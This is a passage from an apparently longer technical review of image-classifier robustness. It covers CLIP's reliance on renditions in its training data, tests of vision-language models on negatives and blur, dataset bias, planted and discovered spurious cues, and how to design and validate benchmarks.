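Removing similar pictures from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on the drawings from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, removing 5.7 million similar pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close matches in the training data therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

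The researchers concluded that CLIP had learned more general features because its training data was large and varied. But they noted a gap in this argument, since their method might remove sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog and still leave many sketches of cats, chairs and cars. CLIP could then combine what it had learned about dogs from photographs with what it had learned about sketches from other objects. Hosseini and colleagues had seen a similar effect when training on negatives of nine digits and ordinary images of the tenth.

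### Removing a whole style

In a follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to close that gap by removing every rendition from the training data, whatever it showed. They defined renditions mainly by texture. Pictures with realistic fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions.

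They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. Because a few missed drawings could spoil the experiment, they accepted a picture only at a threshold where 98% of the classifier's decisions were correct on labelled examples. After discarding millions of uncertain cases, they had 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then applied the same classifiers to the earlier study's pruned collection and found that at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million pictures, still consisted of renditions.

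They then trained CLIP networks on collections of equal size. The table shows average accuracy on several test sets, from which they had also removed pictures in the wrong style.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
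| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The two networks are about equally good at natural images, but the first does less than half as well on renditions because it hasn't trained on them. The researchers repeated the comparison with random LAION selections of 4 million to 57 million images. More photographs improved accuracy on both kinds of picture, but the relative gap between the two training sets stayed about the same.

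A score of 17.8% is still well above chance, since ImageNet-Sketch alone has 1,000 classes. Some of this accuracy may come from renditions that the classifiers missed. If 2% of the natural images were in the wrong category, about a million pictures would be misplaced. But some of it is probably real transfer, because in another experiment, networks that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

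The two studies suggest that CLIP needs some drawings in its training data, but not ones very similar to the test images. Removing the close matches lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by about 5 points, while removing the whole style cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The comparison is rough because the studies used different test sets and training data. It also doesn't show that CLIP can recognise a sketched dog when the only sketches in its training data are of other things, since the first study may have left in some less similar sketches of dogs.

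### Tests of recent multimodal models

Many current models combine an image network like CLIP's with a large language model so they can answer written questions about a picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested such models on 49 kinds of alteration, including negatives. Its main results cover nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The multiple-choice questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions from academic subjects.

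Turning the pictures into negatives lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues conclude that perception depends on absolute colour and reasoning does not. But the models also answered many questions correctly with no picture, which matters for the comparison. The figures below are averages of their results.

| | Original picture | Negative | No picture | Share of the picture's benefit kept |
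|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 88.2% | 78.1% | 41.5% | 0.78 |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% | 0.88 |

The last column is like a transfer ratio, but uses the score without a picture instead of chance. The two tests differ much less on this measure, because the models' scores with and without the original picture were closer together on MMMU-Pro. On that test, 1.4 points is only about seven of the 532 questions. Some of the drop on MMBench may not be a failure, because if a question asks about an object's colour, the negative shows a different one.

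These models handle negatives much better than the small CIFAR-10 networks of 2017, which kept about half of their above-chance accuracy. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but clearly not every network fails almost completely on readable negatives.

The models' other weaknesses don't match what people would find difficult. Severely darkening the pictures lowered accuracy on MMBench by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. Solarizing, which inverts only the brighter pixels, lowered it by 5.6 points even at its mildest setting. Turning pictures upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at full strength. The worst alterations, which resampled or warped the picture, lowered some models' accuracy by up to 34 points.

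In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe older open models as fairly robust to many common alterations, presumably because their training data contain so many examples. They therefore chose noise, blur and snow effects known to cause more trouble. On photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, these effects lowered LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy from 94.1% to 87.3% and LLaVA-1.5's from 90.2% to 87.4%.

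Reducing pictures to their edges lowered performance more. On another set of photographs, LLaVA-NEXT's score fell from 67.5% to 52.4% with edges alone, but only to 65.2% when the researchers cut the pictures into patches and shuffled them. Chandhok and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on texture more than shape. But an edge drawing also lacks colour and background, and a shuffled patch can still contain the outline of an ear or a wheel, so the test doesn't cleanly separate shape from texture.

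Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, tested four open models from the LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3 families on increasingly blurred photographs. Accuracy fell gradually under moderate blur and collapsed under heavy blur. Architecture probably matters as well as training data. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of 84 CLIP models found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the type of image network.

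There is less evidence about closed models. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) compared GPT and Gemini models with two open ones at describing products in flawed photographs. GPT did best overall, but its odds of success were 93.8% lower for blurred images. For example, if it succeeded on 90% of clear photographs, it would succeed on about 36% of blurred ones. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because blur can make the text on a package unreadable to anyone. As of December 2026, there is no known test of the leading closed models on negatives or frequency-flipped images.

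### Exposure or abstraction

Larger models, and small networks trained on negatives, show that neural networks can recognise an object after its surface statistics change. These results don't show how the larger models do it. The web contains scanned film negatives, X-rays, blurred snapshots and badly compressed copies, and developers often alter training images deliberately. A model that classifies negatives well may have learned an abstract concept of a cat, or it may have trained on enough contrast-reversed images to learn to ignore the direction of contrast.

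A harder test of the finished model won't easily settle this. If people can still read images after an alteration, they often have a use for it, so such images are probably on the web and the model may have trained on them. Frequency-flipped images are much less likely to be there, but a model that failed on them might be no worse than a person.

Controlling the training data avoids this problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for renditions, and the same could be done for negatives. One would train a classifier to find pictures with reversed contrast, remove them from a large collection, switch off any colour inversion during training, and train two models of equal size, one with those pictures and one without. If both models classify negatives equally well, exposure to negatives can't explain their accuracy. For renditions, exposure explained more than half of the accuracy.

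## What the results mean for the design of benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test images with a rule for scoring answers. People use the scores to draw conclusions about images outside the set, and the experiments on altered images show several ways these conclusions go wrong.

### What held-out images can't reveal

If the training and test images come from the same source, they share its accidental cues, and a network can rely on those cues without lowering its test score. For example, in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025), researchers cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each picture in datasets such as COIL-100 and Caltech 101. Classifiers given only these patches beat chance on every dataset tested, presumably because lighting or camera settings differed between classes.

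Reshuffling a benchmark's images doesn't test whether a classifier will do as well on newly collected ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, mixed the training and test images of CIFAR-10, split them again in five ways and retrained three networks each time. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, close to its usual 93.0%. On photographs the researchers had newly selected, it scored 84.9%. The five splits show how little the score depends on which of the original images are used for testing, but they all contain the same cues.

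### When a transformed test set is informative

Transforming the test images can break a cue that the training and test sets share. A low score on the transformed images then has several possible causes, and a benchmark has to distinguish between them.

The most important checks are training a network on the altered images and asking people to label them. A network can learn to classify frequency-flipped CIFAR-10 images when trained on them, but there is no evidence that people can label them. Even mild changes need the training check, as the low-pass results for SVHN showed.

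Testing transfer in only one direction can also mislead. For low-pass CIFAR-10, only a comparison of both directions suggested that lost detail, rather than unfamiliar frequency statistics, was the main cause of the failures.

A benchmark should also test more than one network, since DenseNet-121 did best on ordinary CIFAR-10 but worst on the low-pass version. Each repeated run should include a new search for training settings, because a lucky search can make a method look good. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, repeated their entire study three times for this reason, with new settings, starting weights and data splits.

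The strength of a transformation can also change how robust a network appears. Krishnamachari and colleagues' ResNet-50 would look fairly robust in a benchmark that used only a filter radius of 11, and very fragile in one that used only a radius of 7. A better benchmark would plot accuracy against strength for both people and networks.

Developers can train on any transformation they know about. Jo and Bengio's combined training nearly closed the gap on their filtered images, but the test was then little guide to performance on unfamiliar transformations. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) called a similar problem with ordinary benchmarks "creeping overfitting". They recommended changing the dataset regularly, or withholding the test set and limiting how often a team can request a score. For transformed images, organisers could publish some transformations, keep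 others secret and report the two scores separately. The leave-one-out results on MNIST-C suggest that a secret transformation can still be a useful test, even for a network trained on 30 others.

Organisers should choose the secret transformations for readability, not for the damage they do to current networks. Otherwise the benchmark may be hard mainly for networks like those used to build it, as ImageNet-A was. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of many networks on this set. Networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored near chance, while more accurate ones gained at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for every extra point on ImageNet.

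### A plan for testing a CIFAR-10 classifier

Suppose a team wants to know what its CIFAR-10 classifier relies on, and has negatives, low-pass images and frequency flips to test it with. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the training settings using ordinary held-out images only. Record every alteration in the training program, since one that inverts colours would make negatives familiar. Train three architectures, five times each.
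2. Prepare the negatives, the flips, and low-pass images at radii 13, 11, 9, 7 and 5. Add greyscale pictures and their negatives as controls.
3. Train the same architectures on each version, test every network on every version, and calculate transfer ratios in both directions.
4. Ask people to label a sample of each version, without showing anyone the same photograph twice. A thousand independent answers measure an accuracy near 90% to within about two points. For the flips, give some participants labelled examples to practise on, because the flip-trained networks have had 50,000.
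5. Have someone outside the team pick one more readable transformation, and run that test once, at the end.

If a network trained on some version also does badly on it, a low score there says little about the original classifier. Otherwise, the results support these conclusions:

| Result for the original classifier | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on negatives that people can read | It depends on colour or the direction of contrast more than people do | Whether the cue is spurious (a blue background) or reasonable (a frog's green skin) |
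| Does well on negatives | Its answers survive reversed colour and contrast | Whether it uses shape or texture |
| Fails on low-pass images that people can read, while low-pass networks do well on originals | It depends on fine detail that the task doesn't require | Whether the detail is fur or a compression artefact |
| Does well on low-pass images | Coarse detail is enough for it | Whether that detail belongs to the object or the background |
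| Near chance on flips, and people can't read them either | Its rule doesn't work once the frequencies are rearranged | Whether any of its cues are spurious |
| Near chance on flips that people learn to read with little practice | It adapts less well than people do to this change | Whether it could also adapt after a little practice |
| Clearly above chance on flips | Some useful feature survives the flip | Whether the feature has anything to do with the object |

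The greyscale controls help to explain why a classifier fails on negatives. If it classifies greyscale pictures well but not their negatives, the likely cause is the reversed contrast. If it classifies both well and fails only on colour negatives, the likely cause is the reversed colours.

An above-chance score on flips would need a similar follow-up. The flip preserves the sum of the squared pixel values, so if ships tend to be brighter than frogs, some of that difference remains even though the outlines are lost.

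Human scores affect how the classifier's result should be interpreted. Suppose the classifier scores 60% at one filter radius, where a network trained on such images scores 90%. Chance is 10%, so the classifier's transfer ratio is (60 − 10) / (90 − 10), or about 0.63. If people fall from 94% on ordinary pictures to 88% on filtered ones, they keep (88 − 10) / (94 − 10), or 0.93, of their above-chance accuracy, and the classifier depends on fine detail more than they do. If people fall to 65%, they keep about 0.65, and the classifier has no clear disadvantage. The score of the network trained on filtered images would still show that the pictures contain enough information to do better.

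### Collecting the test set again

Transformed images differ from anything most users will submit. Benchmark designers can instead collect new, unaltered photographs in the same way as the old ones and check whether classifiers score as well on them.

Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, whose photographs come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures found by entering keywords into search engines. They traced every CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset. The keywords matter because the classes are less ordinary than their names suggest. For example, the most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth_bomber".

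One researcher then looked through the existing pictures for each keyword and picked similar ones that CIFAR-10 had not used, about 9,000 in all. A second researcher removed unclear or unsuitable candidates. They selected about 2,000 of the remaining pictures in the same keyword proportions as the original and replaced any near-duplicates. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete. This set is CIFAR-10.1, which Carter and colleagues later used.

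All 30 classifiers they tested did worse on the new pictures. Here are five of them:

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13 |
| Random features | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15 |

The ranking barely changed, and no classifier moved more than four places. The best networks also lost the least accuracy. This counts against the explanation that years of competition had fitted the newest networks to the old test pictures, because the newest networks should then have lost the most.

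Several other explanations account for little of the drop. Sampling error accounts for only about one point. About 800 of the old test pictures closely resemble training pictures, which could explain at most another point. Retuning a VGG network raised accuracy by 0.6 points. Adding half of the new pictures to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to about 85.2%, which Recht and colleagues take as evidence that the old and new sets don't differ much. This evidence is weak because the added pictures made up only 2% of the training set.

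The new set may contain more hard pictures. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of easy pictures and 20% of hard ones. If a quarter of the old pictures and half of the new ones are hard, its accuracy falls from 93.5% to 89%. Better networks make fewer errors on both kinds, so the ranking stays the same. Recht and colleagues offer a model like this only as an illustration. They looked at the pictures that most classifiers got wrong and found them recognisable, but they did not measure human accuracy. For an ImageNet test set re-collected in a similar way, Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the old and new pictures.

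Collecting a test set again can show that a classifier's score depends on details of how the pictures were selected, even when nobody has guessed which details matter, but it doesn't identify them. If the new pictures also come from Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, the new test set also misses any cue found throughout that collection.

### Asking which dataset a picture came from

If two datasets sampled the visual world fairly, nobody should be able to tell which one a photograph came from. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to name the source of pictures from twelve datasets, using 1,000 training pictures from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of the datasets were meant mainly for whole scenes and others for single objects, so the researchers repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five of them. Accuracy was 61%, compared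 with 20% for guessing. One dataset had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

They also checked whether such differences matter for recognising objects. Car classifiers scored 53.4% on average on their own dataset and 27.5% on the others, measured by average precision, which rewards ranking pictures with cars above those without. The loss ranged from 73% of the original score for classifiers trained on Caltech-101 to 7% for those trained on PASCAL.

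Larger collections did not solve the problem. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network on a million pictures from each of three web-scale collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures (chance is 33.3%). Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. When Liu and He instead split a single collection at random into three parts, a network could memorise which part each training picture came from, but it scored at chance on new ones. The real collections must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new pictures.

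To test whether the difference came only from technical factors such as image compression, the researchers degraded the training and test pictures in the same way. Accuracy stayed at 78% or more with strong blur and at 68.4% with pictures only 32 pixels wide. They concluded that low-level traces were not the main explanation.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. Pictures in the three collections have different original sizes, and resizing them all to the same size leaves faint traces. The researchers generated meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave them to networks trained to identify which collection a picture came from. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of these textures to DataComp. When the textures were 640 × 640, a common size in CC, the networks assigned about half of them to CC. Resizing every picture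 in two steps, which partly hides the traces, lowered accuracy from around 85% to around 70%.

This shows that the networks use resizing traces, but not that they rely almost entirely on them. Even after the two-step resizing, accuracy was about twice the chance rate. Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the pictures by content, using features from a network called DINOv2, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. But a grouping method finds the largest differences, such as those between people and landscapes, and can miss smaller ones. A simple classifier trained on the same features identified the right collection 67% of the time.

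Dataset recognition detects that two collections differ. It can't detect a cue they have in common, and it doesn't show that a network trained to recognise objects uses the difference. It is most useful before a cross-dataset test, as a warning that the test changes more than the objects. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) applies it this way to breast scans, keeping the image encoder and image preparation the same and changing only the labels, from normal or abnormal to the name of the source dataset. Saleknia and Sabokrou's result suggests also comparing the original image sizes first.

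### Planting false cues and searching for real ones

Benchmark designers can also plant a cue, so that they know what caused a failure. In Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, a network has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that reads every shape correctly scores 75%. Each picture also has one of two colours, which matches the label in 90% of the pictures in one part of the dataset, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. A network that trains on the first two parts and relies on colour will fail badly on the third.

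In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) consider Coloured MNIST too simple to represent real spurious cues, which often involve complicated backgrounds. They used an image generator to make about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in another are in a desert, and the rest are on a beach. Each of the other breeds also has its own usual setting. In the test set, all the bulldogs are on dirt, where most of the training labradors were, and the labradors are in the desert.

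An ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 with ordinary further training scored 72% on the easiest version of this kind and 66% on the hardest, where guessing gives 25%. In another kind of test, two breeds share two settings in training and swap them with the other two breeds in testing. Accuracy on the hardest version of that test was 47%. The best of five special training methods raised the average over all six tests from 63.1% to 71.9%. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well ordinary training did, with no theoretical basis, so a low score on a "hard" version could partly reflect which dogs are hard to make out in which settings.

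A planted cue reveals whether a network follows that cue, but nothing about cues that nobody planted. Finding those requires a search of real data. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, carried one out on ImageNet:

1. For each class, they broke down the activity in a network's next-to-last layer into separate patterns that vary between the training pictures.
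2. For the strongest patterns, they altered a plain grey image until it activated the pattern, which gave a picture of what the pattern responds to.
3. A person looked at ten such pictures per class, along with the training photographs that activated each pattern most, and marked patterns that showed something other than the object.
4. A second person checked the marked patterns.

The first round of labelling took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After the second check, 322 harmful cues remained in 230 classes. To confirm that a cue alone could trigger an answer, the researchers looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Several networks labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas.

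Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal when a network mistakes a feeder for a hummingbird, because a feeder in an ImageNet test picture usually comes with a hummingbird. Accuracy can even be higher for a network that relies more on such cues. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the spurious cues' positive contribution to one network's scores, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 57.4% to 56.8%, but it became much better at scoring real examples of a class above pictures with only the cue (the average AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76).

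Spurious ImageNet is a test set built from 100 of the cues, with 75 photographs for each. Training on a larger version of ImageNet, in which some of the cues are classes of their own, raised one network's AUC from 0.80 to 0.91. A photograph qualified for the test set only if at least two of four networks misclassified it, so the photographs are not a fair sample of feeders or graffiti. The search also depends on a person recognising the cue in a picture, so it would miss patterns too faint to see, such as those Ilyas and colleagues studied.

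### Choosing a model without using the test

Researchers usually train many networks with different settings and report the best one. If they choose it using a validation set that contains the false cue, they will tend to choose a network that relies on the cue. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this is a major reason some methods do worse in careful comparisons than in the papers that introduced them.

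Coloured MNIST makes the effect easy to calculate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each of its three parts in turn, trained on the other two and averaged the three test scores. Suppose a researcher simply picks whichever rule does best on validation pictures from the two training parts:

- With the 10% part hidden, colour is right for 85% of the validation pictures and shape for 75%. The researcher picks colour, which scores 10% on the hidden part.
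- With either of the other parts hidden, colour is right about half the time. The researcher picks shape, which scores 75%.

The average is (10 + 75 + 75) / 3, or 53.3%. The actual scores were close, at 52.0% for ordinary training and 51.8% for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method designed to find features that work equally well in every training set.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used validation pictures from the hidden part instead, ordinary training scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. Both ways of choosing a network used the same 20 training runs per search. IRM had therefore produced networks that relied mostly on shape, but they were not chosen when the ordinary validation set was used.

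It is still not acceptable to choose settings on the test shift, because in practice nobody has labels for pictures from the conditions that a network will meet later. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that choosing this way favours methods with more settings to tune, since they get more chances to fit the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers state clearly when they have done it and limit their access to the test data. They also argue that a method for handling new conditions is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

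Under those rules, the special methods lost most of their apparent advantage. Averaged across seven datasets, none of the eight beat ordinary training by more than one point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Gains can still be larger on particular kinds of cue, as the Spawrious results show. In a benchmark of transformed images, a team that tunes its network on negative images therefore needs a different transformation for the final test.

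### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

Even a well-run test on negatives or blurred pictures might say little about new cameras, places or photographers. Taori and colleagues examined this with 204 ImageNet networks. They first had to allow for the fact that more accurate networks usually do better on every test set. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard network's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on the old one, and defined

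effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − β(accuracy on the old set).

For example, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 predicts a new accuracy of about 1.62 × the old accuracy − 65.5. The Shake-Shake network with Cutout scored 97.1% on the old pictures, so its predicted accuracy on the new ones is 91.8%. The network actually scored 93.0%, which makes its effective robustness about 1.2 points, roughly the size of the sampling error.

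Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness on artificial changes with effective robustness on the re-collected ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur and −0.05 for adversarial changes. Most methods that made networks more robust to artificial changes gave little or no benefit on the new photographs. Training on much more data sometimes helped slightly. The best network trained this way reduced the expected drop from 8.6 points to 7.5.

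This is good evidence against using an average corruption score to predict performance on new photographs, but weaker evidence against transformed tests in general. If the re-collected photographs are hard mainly because more of them show unusual views or unclear objects, there is no reason to expect robustness to noise to help. Taori and colleagues found that some individual changes, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than others. But networks trained with those two changes did not do substantially better on the new photographs, so the relationship is probably not causal.

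Training on artificially altered images helps more on ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions. Taori and colleagues report that training on photographs heavily altered with two combined methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points. Training on artificial changes can therefore prepare a network for some natural changes but not others.

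Part of the difference may come from frequency shortcuts that remain in some test sets but not in others. Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend that future benchmarks check explicitly for such shortcuts. A designer could do this by applying their filtering test to the new images and counting false positives as well as true positives.
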